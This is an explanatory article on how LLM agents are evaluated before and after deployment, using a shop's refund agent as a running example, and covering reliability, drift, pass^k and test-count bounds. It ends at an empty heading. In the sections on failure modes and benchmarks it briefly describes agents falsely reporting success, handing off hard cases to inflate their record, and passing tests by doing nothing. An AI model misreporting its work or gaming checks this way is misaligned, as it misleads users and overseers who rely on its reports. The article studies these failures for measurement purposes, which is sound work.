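# Evaluating LLM agents before and after deployment, and measuring their reliability over time

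## What is measured before and after an agent is deployed

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. Shops use agents to answer customers, programmers use them to change code, and technical staff use them to trace faults in computer systems. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often it does the work properly, what happens when it does not, and whether the findings hold over time. Developers can evaluate an agent on prepared tasks before release or on real work afterwards.

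Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model calls a tool that looks up the order, compares the date and price with the refund policy in its instructions, calls another tool that issues the refund, and tells the customer that $40 is on its way. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that feeds each result back to the model until the task ends. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, results and final answer. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. The same model may handle refunds well in one scaffold and badly in another whose lookup tool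 leaves out the delivery date.

### Deciding whether a run succeeded

The agent's last message is poor evidence of success. The AI company Anthropic, in its engineering notes, distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Ground truth is the correct result, established independently of the agent. In τ-bench, which tests agents in simulated airline and retail service, every task has a target database state, and a program compares the final state with it (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

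A program of that sort cannot check whether the agent explained the refund policy clearly. For such questions, developers use human reviewers, who are slow and expensive, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades an agent's output or trajectory against written criteria. Judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of runs, but they have biases. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the answers, a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own output. It adds that agreement between several judges cannot reveal a bias they share. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, would accept a judge's grade only as a supplement to other measures. A judge that is given only the conversation also cannot check whether the $40 left the shop's account.

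### From a fixed test set to live traffic

Offline evaluation tests an agent on prepared tasks, without real users or consequences. Deployment-time evaluation, or online evaluation, measures the agent on the real work it does after release. Usage varies, and Mohammadi and colleagues count a simulation that reacts to the agent as online, even with no customer present. The table lists the main settings in rough order of realism.

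| Setting | What the tester controls | Who bears the risk | Does anyone know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Requests, order records, grading | Nobody outside the test | Yes, in advance |
| Simulated shop and customers | Starting records, tools, the simulated customer's goal | Nobody outside the test | Usually, as a target state |
| Replay of logged requests | The choice of past requests | Nobody, if the logs stay private | Partly, from what happened at the time |
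| Shadow run | The version under test, but not the requests | Nobody, if the scaffold blocks real refunds | Not at the time; the live version's action offers a comparison |
| Canary release | The share of traffic and the rule for withdrawal | A small share of customers, and the shop | Rarely; complaints and reversed refunds stand in |
| A/B test | Random assignment of customers to versions | Every customer who gets the worse version, and the shop | Rarely; testers compare average outcomes |
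| Continuous monitoring | Only what to record and which runs to review | All customers, and the shop | Only for runs that somebody checks |

Settings further down the table are more realistic, but the tester has less control and knows less about what the right answer is, so the artificial settings are still useful. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate cloud services, says that nobody should claim more for an agent than the most demanding setting used can support.

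A fixed test set for the refund agent might hold 300 written requests, each with an order record and the correct decision. Every version faces the same requests, so versions are easy to compare. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often failures will occur in use, and the two need different mixes of requests. A set meant to find faults is full of awkward cases. The number of faults it finds is a poor guide to reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

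In a simulated environment, a second language model usually plays the customer, following a set goal and character, while the agent works on a copy of the shop's database. The conversation can take any course, but the target state of the database stays the same. Testers can also use fault injection, deliberately causing errors such as a refund tool timing out, to see how the agent copes. Designers invent both the customers and the faults, which is a weakness. Zhao and colleagues note that real incidents may develop gradually, coincide, or start with an outside supplier, whereas injected faults tend to be simpler.

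Replay tests an agent on logged requests instead of invented ones, so it misses any work that the log doesn't contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives two examples: requests that users never made because the old system was slow, and tasks that staff had diverted by hand. Replaying conversations adds another problem. If the new version asks for a photograph of the kettle where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits, and from that point the replay no longer represents a real conversation.

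In a shadow run, a new version processes live requests, but its output doesn't take effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a setup in which both versions receive the same input, only the live one acts, and the system records where they diverge. This works well for a search engine, where *PEAR* (2026) uses it to score rankings that users never see. It works less well for an agent that talks to customers and issues payments. The customer responds only to the live version, and the shadow version's refund call has to go to a dummy tool, so the comparison is most reliable for the first decision and becomes less reliable with each turn.

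A canary release is the new version's first use with real customers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests a share of around ten per cent, with automatic withdrawal if the measurements worsen. A canary release limits damage, but it may not show what caused a change in the measurements. If the shop tries the new version only on customers in one region, a rise in complaints may be due to the region's courier. An A/B test addresses this problem by randomly assigning live traffic to two versions and comparing the outcomes. Shops can combine several evaluation settings. *CARE* (2026), which concerns a customer-service agent in production, describes a simulation test, then a review of the stored trajectories, and finally a period in which the new version serves part of the traffic while the old one serves the rest. The main measure in that last stage is customer satisfaction, which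 can be high even when a refund is wrong, for example when a customer receives $400 instead of $40.

Continuous monitoring covers all of an agent's live work for as long as it runs, usually without a second version for comparison. The methods are less settled than those for testing. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, drew on three workshops and a literature review for a report on monitoring AI systems after release. It recorded repeated calls for guidance on basic matters such as field studies and incident tracking.

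### Reliability and capability

In software engineering, reliability is the probability that software works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, writes it as R(t1, t2), the probability of performing as required from time t1 to time t2. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, lists four things that anyone using the word must specify: the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale. For the refund agent, the function might be settling refund requests according to policy, and the operating conditions might be this shop's customers, tools and rules. A failure might be any wrong payment, wrong refusal or false statement, and the time scale might be the month of December.

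*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the period in future tasks instead of calendar time, which suits an agent that works on demand. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the duration of a single task instead. This introduces the task horizon, which is the length of a task in dependent steps or in the time a skilled person would need. An agent could be reliable over many tasks but not over a long one. For example, it may settle thousands of short refunds without trouble and still lose track of what it is doing in a single order of twelve items.

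A benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of tasks that an agent completes. It does not specify a time period or an operating environment, though both change the result a great deal. Engineers describe the environment with an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of request in use. If p(x) is the share of requests of kind x and f(x) is the agent's probability of failing on that kind, the probability of failure on the next request is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over all kinds. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of ordinary refunds and on 30% of refunds for orders that came in several parcels. It fails on 1.6% of refund requests in a shop where 2% of them concern such orders. The same agent fails on 9.7% in a furniture shop where the share is 30%, and on 15.5% in a test set with equal numbers of each kind.

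The period that a reliability claim covers matters as much. At 200 requests a day, a failure rate of 1.6% means about three failures daily, and the chance of a day without any is roughly 4% if failures are independent. They may well not be, since one outage can spoil fifty conversations at once. A complete claim therefore has to be specific. Zhao's example for a billing-support system specifies the customers, the version, the unit (one conversation), the severity at which a failure counts, a failure rate below 2.5% with 95% confidence, and the period after which the claim expires.

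Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet be applied to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unacceptable route, it may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing, so failure, profile and conditions all lack firm definitions. They instead use twelve metrics to measure aspects of behaviour. Zhao in effect replies that the concept still applies and only the modelling gets harder. Whether the classical definition is usable seems to depend largely on the agent. A shop can count its refund requests and define a wrong refund, but for a general assistant with a web browser, Rabanser and colleagues' objection looks right for now.

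Capability is what an agent can do, as shown on selected tasks, and is distinct from reliability. An agent that resolves a difficult multi-parcel refund in three attempts out of five has shown the capability, but it is too inconsistent to do the job unsupervised. Consistency is how far repeated runs of the same task give the same result. It is not enough for reliability either, since an agent that refuses every valid refund is perfectly consistent. A less capable agent that settles only refunds under $50 and passes the rest to staff may be very reliable within those limits.

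### Ways of failing

Zhao and colleagues use an old distinction between a fault, an error and a failure. For the refund agent, the fault might be an outdated policy page, the error might be the agent's conclusion that a 45-day-old order still qualifies, and the failure might be the payment. A check on the amount or the date between the conclusion and the payment can keep an error from becoming a failure.

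Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually as conditions worsen or tasks lengthen. If the order database becomes slow, an agent that degrades gracefully takes longer and settles fewer refunds but still answers questions about opening hours. A brittle agent starts guessing purchase dates as soon as the first lookup fails.

A safe failure is visible, limited in harm and recoverable. Suppose the refund tool times out and nobody can yet tell whether the money moved. The agent fails safely if it stops, tells the customer that the refund is unconfirmed and opens a ticket for staff. If it tries again, the shop may pay twice. Whether the ticket counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as reliable behaviour when an agent without sufficient grounds abstains or calls in a person, and *CARE* likewise treats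 an appropriate handover as a correct outcome. The handover has to be appropriate because an agent can otherwise get a perfect record by handing over everything difficult. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how many eligible cases the agent attempted.

A silent failure is a failed run that raises no error and may report success. The silence can arise at different points:

- The tool may return a normal-looking but wrong result, such as "refund accepted" for a payment that the bank then rejects. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with this case.
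- The agent may tell the customer that the refund is done when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success.
- The scaffold may write the error to a log that nobody reads. This counts as silent for Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, whose test is whether the error signal reaches a person in a form that person can act on.

Wu's test is broader than the usual definition and probably more useful for a shop, because a log that nobody reads doesn't help the customer.

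### What can change after release

Drift is a change over time in the agent, its tools, its users or its tasks that alters performance. Any of the following can happen without the shop's programmers changing the agent's code.

- The company that hosts the model replaces or adjusts it, perhaps under the same name.
- A tool changes its format. If the refund tool starts to read amounts in cents, a $40 refund becomes 40 cents.
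- The shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, and the old text stays in the documents that the agent consults.
- Different customers arrive, or the same ones behave differently. December brings people returning gifts without a receipt, and some customers learn which wording gets a refund.
- The agent's memory fills up. A mistaken note that a supervisor waived the receipt rule can serve as a precedent in later conversations.

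The measurement method can also change. Zhao points out that a new judge model or revised criteria will change the measured failure rate even if the service to customers stays the same.

Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about reliability goes out of date, so when a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, somebody must document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is sound advice for changes made by the team running the agent, because the team knows when it made them. But model hosts and tool suppliers may change their products without notice, and customers never give notice when their behavior changes. To detect those changes, the team has to measure the agent's live work and have some way to distinguish real drift from normal week-to-week variation.

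## How researchers and companies evaluate agents, and why they differ

Most published research tests agents on prepared tasks, while companies that use agents rely more on staff who check the output, A/B tests and user feedback. This is partly because they need to know different things. A researcher with a new planning method wants to show that it beats older methods on tasks that anyone can rerun. An online shop with a refund agent wants to know whether the agent is good enough for its customers this month. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with people who build products on language models, makes a similar distinction between testing a model with benchmarks and evaluating a whole product in the setting where people use it.

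### Counts of the research literature

One detailed count comes from a review of work on agent evaluation. On June 5, 2024, its authors searched Google Scholar and four publishers' databases for academic papers. They also used an ordinary Google search to find grey literature, material from outside academic publishing such as company blogs and software documentation. Two of them independently screened titles, abstracts and full texts, and the team followed citations to find more sources. They ended up with 134 academic and 27 grey sources, and coded each for when evaluation takes place, what it measures and who does the grading.

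| What the source describes | Academic sources (134) | Grey sources (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment only | 125 (93.28%) | 12 (44.44%) |
| Evaluation after deployment | 3 (2.24%) | 4 (14.81%) |
| Continuous evaluation | 6 (4.48%) | 11 (40.74%) |
| Fixed, predefined test cases | 131 (97.76%) | 22 (81.48%) |
| Fully automated grading | 118 (88.06%) | 12 (44.44%) |
| Use of the results to improve the agent | 39 (29.10%) | 22 (81.48%) |

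The reviewers conclude that academic work largely neglects what happens after release and that industry is more aware of the need for monitoring. The first conclusion has better support, but both have problems.

One problem is that the search terms favored benchmark papers. The query combined "large language model", "LLM" or "agent" with "evaluate", "benchmark" or "test". A paper that introduces a benchmark matches almost by definition, and such papers are nearly always about offline testing. An account of running an agent for eight months might use words like "incidents", "monitoring" and "uptime" instead, and be harder to find. The 93% therefore partly reflects how many benchmark papers there are. The word "LLM" was also enough to match the first half of the query, so papers about plain language models could get in. That may help explain why the reviewers found that two thirds of the academic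 sources mainly evaluated the model rather than the system around it.

The grey sources have a different weakness. The reviewers described them as tools, frameworks and platforms for evaluation, and judged their credibility partly by how popular they were on GitHub and how well they were maintained. A monitoring platform supports continuous evaluation because that is what its maker sells, so its existence shows what companies could use but not whether its buyers look at the results. Comparing these tools with papers is therefore not the same as comparing companies with researchers. The contrast is still unlikely to result from the small sample. With only 27 grey sources, even if they were a random sample, the true share that evaluates only before deployment could lie anywhere between about 28% and 63%, which is far below the 93% for papers.

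The review also seems to have used one coding for two different questions. The first is whether a source relies on aggregate measures, such as an overall success rate, or also looks at intermediate steps. The second is whether it evaluates the model or the whole system. A source can use an aggregate measure and still evaluate the whole system, as τ-bench, the simulated airline and retail test, does with its success rate. Yet the academic counts are identical for both questions (89, 29 and 16), and for the grey sources, the review reports the results about measures under the headings "model-level" and "system-level". This doesn't directly affect the counts of when evaluation happens, but it lowers confidence in the coding. The reviewers report good agreement between the two people who screened the sources (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure concerns which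 sources to include, not how to classify them.

The review is also old for this field. It first appeared in November 2024, and its March 2025 revision still relies on the June 2024 search, apart from some later additions.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) gives a newer count. It surveys 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, 326 of them from 2025 or 2026, and sorts them by stage of development. A paper can belong to more than one stage. Testing and assurance appears in 215 papers, and maintenance and evolution, which includes monitoring and repair after release, appears in 49. The survey also grades the evidence behind each contribution. Of the 517 contributions with a direct evaluation, 464 are in the grade that covers most of the bounded, controlled studies, and 37 are in the two higher grades, which are for evidence from real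 engineering work and continuing operation. The split is more uneven for contributions on testing, at 230 to 10. Maintenance has the most contributions in the highest grade, with nine, but they come from only seven studies.

These figures can't extend the 2024 series, because the earlier reviewers counted sources and recorded the timing of the evidence, while Ge and colleagues count contributions and grade how realistic the evidence is. The collection is also incomplete. Its main part contains only papers with some evidence of publication or acceptance, which excluded 1,043 preprints, and it omits company work that was never written up. In a supplementary sample of 150 papers, testing was still the largest category, but it did not stay ahead of maintenance under every plausible recoding. Still, two teams using different methods found controlled tests to be far more common than evidence from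 use, and the second found this after agents had spread widely in business.

Researchers also measure a narrow range of qualities. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) cites a review of 84 papers in which technical measures such as accuracy and speed dominate. Only a minority of them covered safety, costs and benefits, or users' experience.

The authors of the 2024 review propose a process of continuous evaluation as a remedy. It has four steps:

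1. The team writes an evaluation plan from the users' goals, the legal requirements and the agent's design, and ranks the scenarios by risk.
2. It builds test cases from public benchmarks, expert knowledge, logs and, where real data are scarce, synthetic examples.
3. It tests the agent offline before release and keeps measuring it online afterwards, looking at intermediate steps as well as final results.
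4. It uses the findings both for quick adjustments to the running agent and for slower changes to its design, and adds new failures to the test cases.

The cycle then begins again. The reviewers warn that too many quick adjustments can make the agent less stable. They demonstrated the process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals, using test cases that tax professionals and the tax office helped write. Because they worked on the project mostly before deployment, they ran offline tests and a pilot in a simulated environment but never reached the online stage. The example shows that a team can follow the first steps, but it provides no evidence that the full cycle makes an agent more reliable.

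### What companies with agents in use do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about companies in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the developers of 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the survey responses, 86 were about agents in production or in a pilot. The 20 agents covered in the interviews did work such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, diagnosing faults in computer systems and answering questions from staff. Fourteen were in full production and six were in a late pilot.

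Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one had experts label a set from scratch, and four built theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets. In the interviews, a common way to build such a set for offline testing was to start with some questions and agreed answers, collect real conversations once people were using the agent, and have experts add the useful ones.

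In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's output, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question. If they were a random sample, the true share for human checking could be from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose more than one method, so the 74% includes those who combine human checking with other methods. The paper's abstract says that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

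All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In two of these teams, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the responses with low confidence and a random sample of those with high confidence. The random sample can reveal cases where the judge is confident but wrong, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

Companies also limit how much their agents do on their own. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent runs for at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had given their agent a fixed workflow. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks, and it chooses only how to do each of these. The teams said they set these limits because the tasks are difficult, the model's plans are unpredictable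 and long runs take time.

Short runs and human checking go together. If an engineer has to approve every action an agent recommends, the approval is both a safeguard and a form of evaluation, but it only produces a measurement if somebody records how often the engineer rejects an action. That measurement applies to the agent under supervision. A company that later removes the reviewer, or lets the agent run for fifty steps instead of five, can't assume that its earlier results still hold.

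The interviewed teams gave several reasons for not using benchmarks. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its agent to each client would need a separate benchmark for each, because clients' tools and even local dialects differ. Many tasks also have no quick test of success. The team with the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only when they lead to a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Coding is an exception, since developers can quickly check whether a program compiles and passes its tests.

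Agents also often lack a baseline for comparison. Only 39% of respondents had compared theirs with an alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. An HR agent in the study replaced a mix of software and manual procedures that would have been hard to score as a single system.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents. Their survey supports this only loosely. In it, 38% put "core technical performance" first among five kinds of challenge, but that category also covers speed, scale and computing resources, and only 29 people answered. The interviews are better evidence because they show what teams gave up for reliability. Some agents can read data but not change anything, others work in a copy of the real system until their changes pass a check, and many serve only the company's own employees.

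The sample limits what the study can show about evaluation. The researchers started with their own contacts at large technology companies, then widened the search, and they advertised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. All answers are the developers' own accounts, and the researchers did not audit the systems. They also set out to describe successful deployments, so a company that withdrew its agent after a month is unlikely to appear. We therefore can't tell whether teams without a benchmark fail more often than teams with one. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence about practice in 2025 rather than lasting estimates of how common each practice is. The findings on step limits may become outdated first, because they reflect the models that teams were using at the time,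 such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

One finding from the interviews that is relevant to drift is that a team's scaffold, prompts and evaluations become fitted over time to one model's behaviour. A newer model can then break a working agent, even if it scores higher on public benchmarks. For example, if the shop's scaffold expects the order number before the amount, as the old model always wrote them, a better model that writes the amount first could stop refunds altogether. At least one team keeps an older model running alongside the new one for this reason. Teams also gave model upgrades as a reason for not training models on their own data, since they would have to repeat the training for each new version. The study doesn't measure how often upgrades break agents. Regression tests, which check that whatever used to work still works, should find these failures before release, but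 most of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set to run.

The product teams that van der Maden and her co-authors studied were even less systematic. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built on other companies' models and whose work was not limited to agents. Their practices ranged from informal "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right, to organising how the company evaluates its products. Van der Maden and colleagues cite similar findings from a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, with 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the testing effort and only 36.3% of respondents had proper evaluation mechanisms.

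Van der Maden and her co-authors argue that informal judgement is a necessary response to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. They describe a team at Google that wanted to know whether podcasts with AI-written scripts were entertaining, and found that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales captured this. This is a good argument for having people read the output, but a weaker one for relying on that alone, because a small sample can miss infrequent failures. If the refund agent fails on 1.6% of requests, someone who reads 20 random conversations has about a 72% chance of seeing no failure.

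In the same interviews, the researchers found what they call the results-actionability gap. Teams collect evaluation data but can't use it to make improvements, because they can't tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic had this problem with its own research agent. Users complained that the agent missed information that was easy to find, and the developers could not tell whether it was writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into tool failures. They found the causes only after they began recording the steps of each run in production. Neither an offline success rate nor a satisfaction score from live users would have helped much, because neither shows the steps the agent took.

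### Why research stays with prepared tasks

The counts show that research favours offline tests, but they don't show why. There are several plausible reasons, and the evidence for them varies.

Prepared tasks can be repeated, so different groups can build on each other's results. For example, the TravelPlanner benchmark asks for multi-day itineraries that meet many conditions at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the benchmark's results through several papers. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases, although it met individual conditions far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and combining such models with external programs that check the plan raised this to about 65%. Because the benchmark stayed the same, comparing these results shows that the checking programs contributed a great deal.

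Results from live systems are rarely this easy to compare. Ge and colleagues give the example of ADR, which detects security problems in agents. Its makers report false alarms in production as a share of the alerts that analysts examined, but false alarms on a benchmark as a share of tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable. Comparing results is even harder between two companies that have different customers and define failure differently.

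Cost can also push researchers towards offline tests and companies away from them. Mohammadi and colleagues note that offline tests are cheaper and simpler to run, though they represent an agent's real performance less accurately. The saving is especially large for researchers, because someone else has usually built the benchmark already. A company in a specialised field would have to spend months building its own with expensive experts, whereas it already has live users.

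The incentives of academic publishing probably contribute to this imbalance. Van der Maden and her co-authors cite an earlier survey by Zhou and colleagues, in which 77% of respondents who evaluate text-generating systems said they did so mainly to report results in academic papers. Zhou and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to use familiar measures even where others would suit the system better. But they surveyed only 61 people, most of them academics, before the boom in language models that began in 2022. The survey shows that the incentive exists among academics, but it provides little evidence of how much of the present imbalance it causes.

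Speed may be a related factor. A researcher can run a benchmark in days, while a study of an agent in use takes months, and the company may replace the underlying model in the meantime. More than 90% of the papers in the 2026 survey date from the last two years, so there has been little time for long studies. This is an inference from the dates, not something researchers have reported.

Lack of access is better documented. Most agents in use are proprietary, and companies seldom let outsiders study them. Even Pan and colleagues, who only wanted to interview the developers, had to rely on personal contacts, promise confidentiality and publish the cases without names. To study the trajectories themselves, a researcher would need the company's logs, which are often sensitive. In the same survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Removing names from a log of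 medical insurance requests may not make it safe to share, and removing more may take out the details that explain why the agent failed.

Company agents also work under conditions that are hard for outsiders to reproduce. Mohammadi and colleagues point to role-based access, where an agent may use only the data its user is allowed to see. The right answer to a question about salaries depends on who is asking. They add that companies need records for audits and have longer, more complex interactions with their agents, and that research rarely deals with these requirements.

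Running fault injection on real users would also be wrong, since each induced error could cost someone money or leave them without an answer. Several interviewed teams were similarly cautious and released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and an expert is close at hand.

Finally, live work seldom comes with a known right answer, and finding one may take a long time, as the insurance team's delayed losses show. Collecting live data doesn't remove the problem. Ge and colleagues describe NEXUS, a monitoring system that recorded events for about ten weeks. Its pilot with real trajectories covered only 15 production tasks, which had no labels to show whether drift had occurred. Its makers could show that the recording worked, but not that the system could detect drift.

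Limited access and missing ground truth seem the most important of these reasons, because they stop even researchers who have the desire, time and money to study agents in use. Publishing incentives may well make things worse, but changing what journals reward would not give researchers access to the companies' logs or labels for the runs in them.

### What prepared tests do well

Apart from convenience, the main reason to test offline is that it finds faults before they harm anyone. If a new prompt makes the refund agent wrongly approve refunds for 45-day-old orders, a shop with a test for this case finds out in minutes and loses nothing. A shop that relies on monitoring finds out after it has paid some customers, and one that relies on complaints may never find out, since few people complain about an undeserved refund.

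Ge and colleagues provide some direct evidence that this works in practice, from a four-month pilot of AgentEval, a tool that tests agents during development. Of the 23 alerts it raised, eight were regressions, meaning that something that used to work had stopped working, twelve were borderline and three were false. The developers made 14 changes in response to the test results. About a third of the alerts were therefore clearly useful, which is reasonable if alerts are quick to check. The pilot can't show how many regressions the tests missed. It also can't show exactly how much time the tool saved, because the developers measured their investigation time differently before and during the pilot.

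Offline tests also let researchers change one thing at a time, which can show that a plausible improvement doesn't work. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in a 2026 study of ten leading agents, neither giving an agent more time to reason nor letting it choose the best of several attempts reliably helped. Longer reasoning stopped being useful once the agent had too much material to keep track of, and with several attempts the agent often could not tell which one had succeeded. This would be difficult to see in live use. If the shop gave its agent more time to reason in the same week that a sale began, it could not separate the two effects without an A/B test on real customers.

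Researchers use prepared tasks to score agents, and have also learned a good deal from them about how agents fail. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and test frameworks, and found that the same kinds of failure recurred even though the teams had worked separately. In one benchmark of ambiguous requests, for example, models tended to make up missing information when they should have asked for it. A shop can test whether its agent invents an order number when the customer hasn't given one, before a real customer runs into the problem.

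Albayaydh and colleagues describe three faults that can make benchmark scores too high. The test tasks may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The task description may give away the solution. Or the program that checks the answers may accept wrong ones. When researchers correct such faults, scores change even though the agents have not, so a rise or fall from one year to the next may be partly due to changes in the benchmark. Using private tasks from a company's own work avoids much of the contamination, and regularly adding new tasks also helps. Neither guarantees that a higher score will lead to better results with customers, which only studies that measure both scores and customer results can establish.

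Some companies combine the two approaches. Ge and colleagues describe how the digital bank Nubank manages changes to its customer-support agents. A new version must pass an offline evaluation before the bank gradually releases it to customers. Before switching to another model, the bank establishes a separate baseline for that model, which addresses the trouble with upgrades that the interviewed teams described. The agent hands the customer to a person if the request falls outside its defined routines, if it can't retrieve the data or if its confidence is low. The bank uses what it learns from live conversations in later changes. Nubank's developers report on five deployments run this way, but they have not separately measured the effect of the handover rule or checked whether the agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

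## What a limited number of test runs can prove

A team that tests each new version of its agent before release, as Nubank does, still has to decide how much a passed test proves. An agent may succeed on a request today and fail on the same request tomorrow, and no team can test every request customers might send. The conclusions a team can draw depend on how many runs it makes, how it chooses the requests, and how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

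### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can generate ten programs, run tests on each and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right every time.

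Testers estimate both measures from n runs of each task, where n is at least k. If c of the n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), or one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Testers then average each estimate over all tasks.

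Suppose the refund agent settles a request correctly in 8 runs out of 10. Of the 120 possible groups of three runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because with only two failures, every group of three includes a success. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51 for pass^3. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the cube more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The formula with C(c, k) doesn't have this bias.

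In τ-bench's simulated shop, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

As Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that could fail on any task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 0.9 chance of success each time it tries any task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. The second always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass^8 is 0.90. The second is usually easier to deploy, because the team can find out which tasks it fails and give them to staff. If it fails only on orders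 that came in several parcels, for example, a rule that counts parcels can pick those orders out. No such rule helps with the first agent, because it could fail on any request.

The second agent loses this advantage if nobody can recognise the difficult tasks in advance, since both agents then fail one customer in ten. The first agent is better where a program can check each result before it takes effect. Retrying once after a failure raises its success rate to 99%, while the second agent fails the tenth task however often it tries. Retrying works well for code with good tests, but less well for refunds, where a wrong first attempt may already have moved money.

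A high pass^k shows only that an agent is consistent on the tasks in the test. In τ-bench, repeated runs share the same customer instructions and starting database, and differ only in what the two language models write. The tasks may also be faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing would pass the same tasks every time, so its pass^k would be 0.38 for any k.

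### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the agent passes all n test runs. If the runs are independent and the agent's true probability of failing on a request is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out any p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

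If the refund agent passes all 300 of the shop's prepared requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 1,000 tests with no failures, this upper bound falls to 0.3%, but an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day could still fail about 300 times daily. The actual rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show that. The team would need 300,000 tests with no failures to lower the bound to one failure a day. A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

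At this volume, even a failure with a probability of one in a million has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 30 days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

The 3/n bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If an LLM judge detects only half of them, 1,000 runs with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, rather than 0.3%.

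### Representative and independent tests

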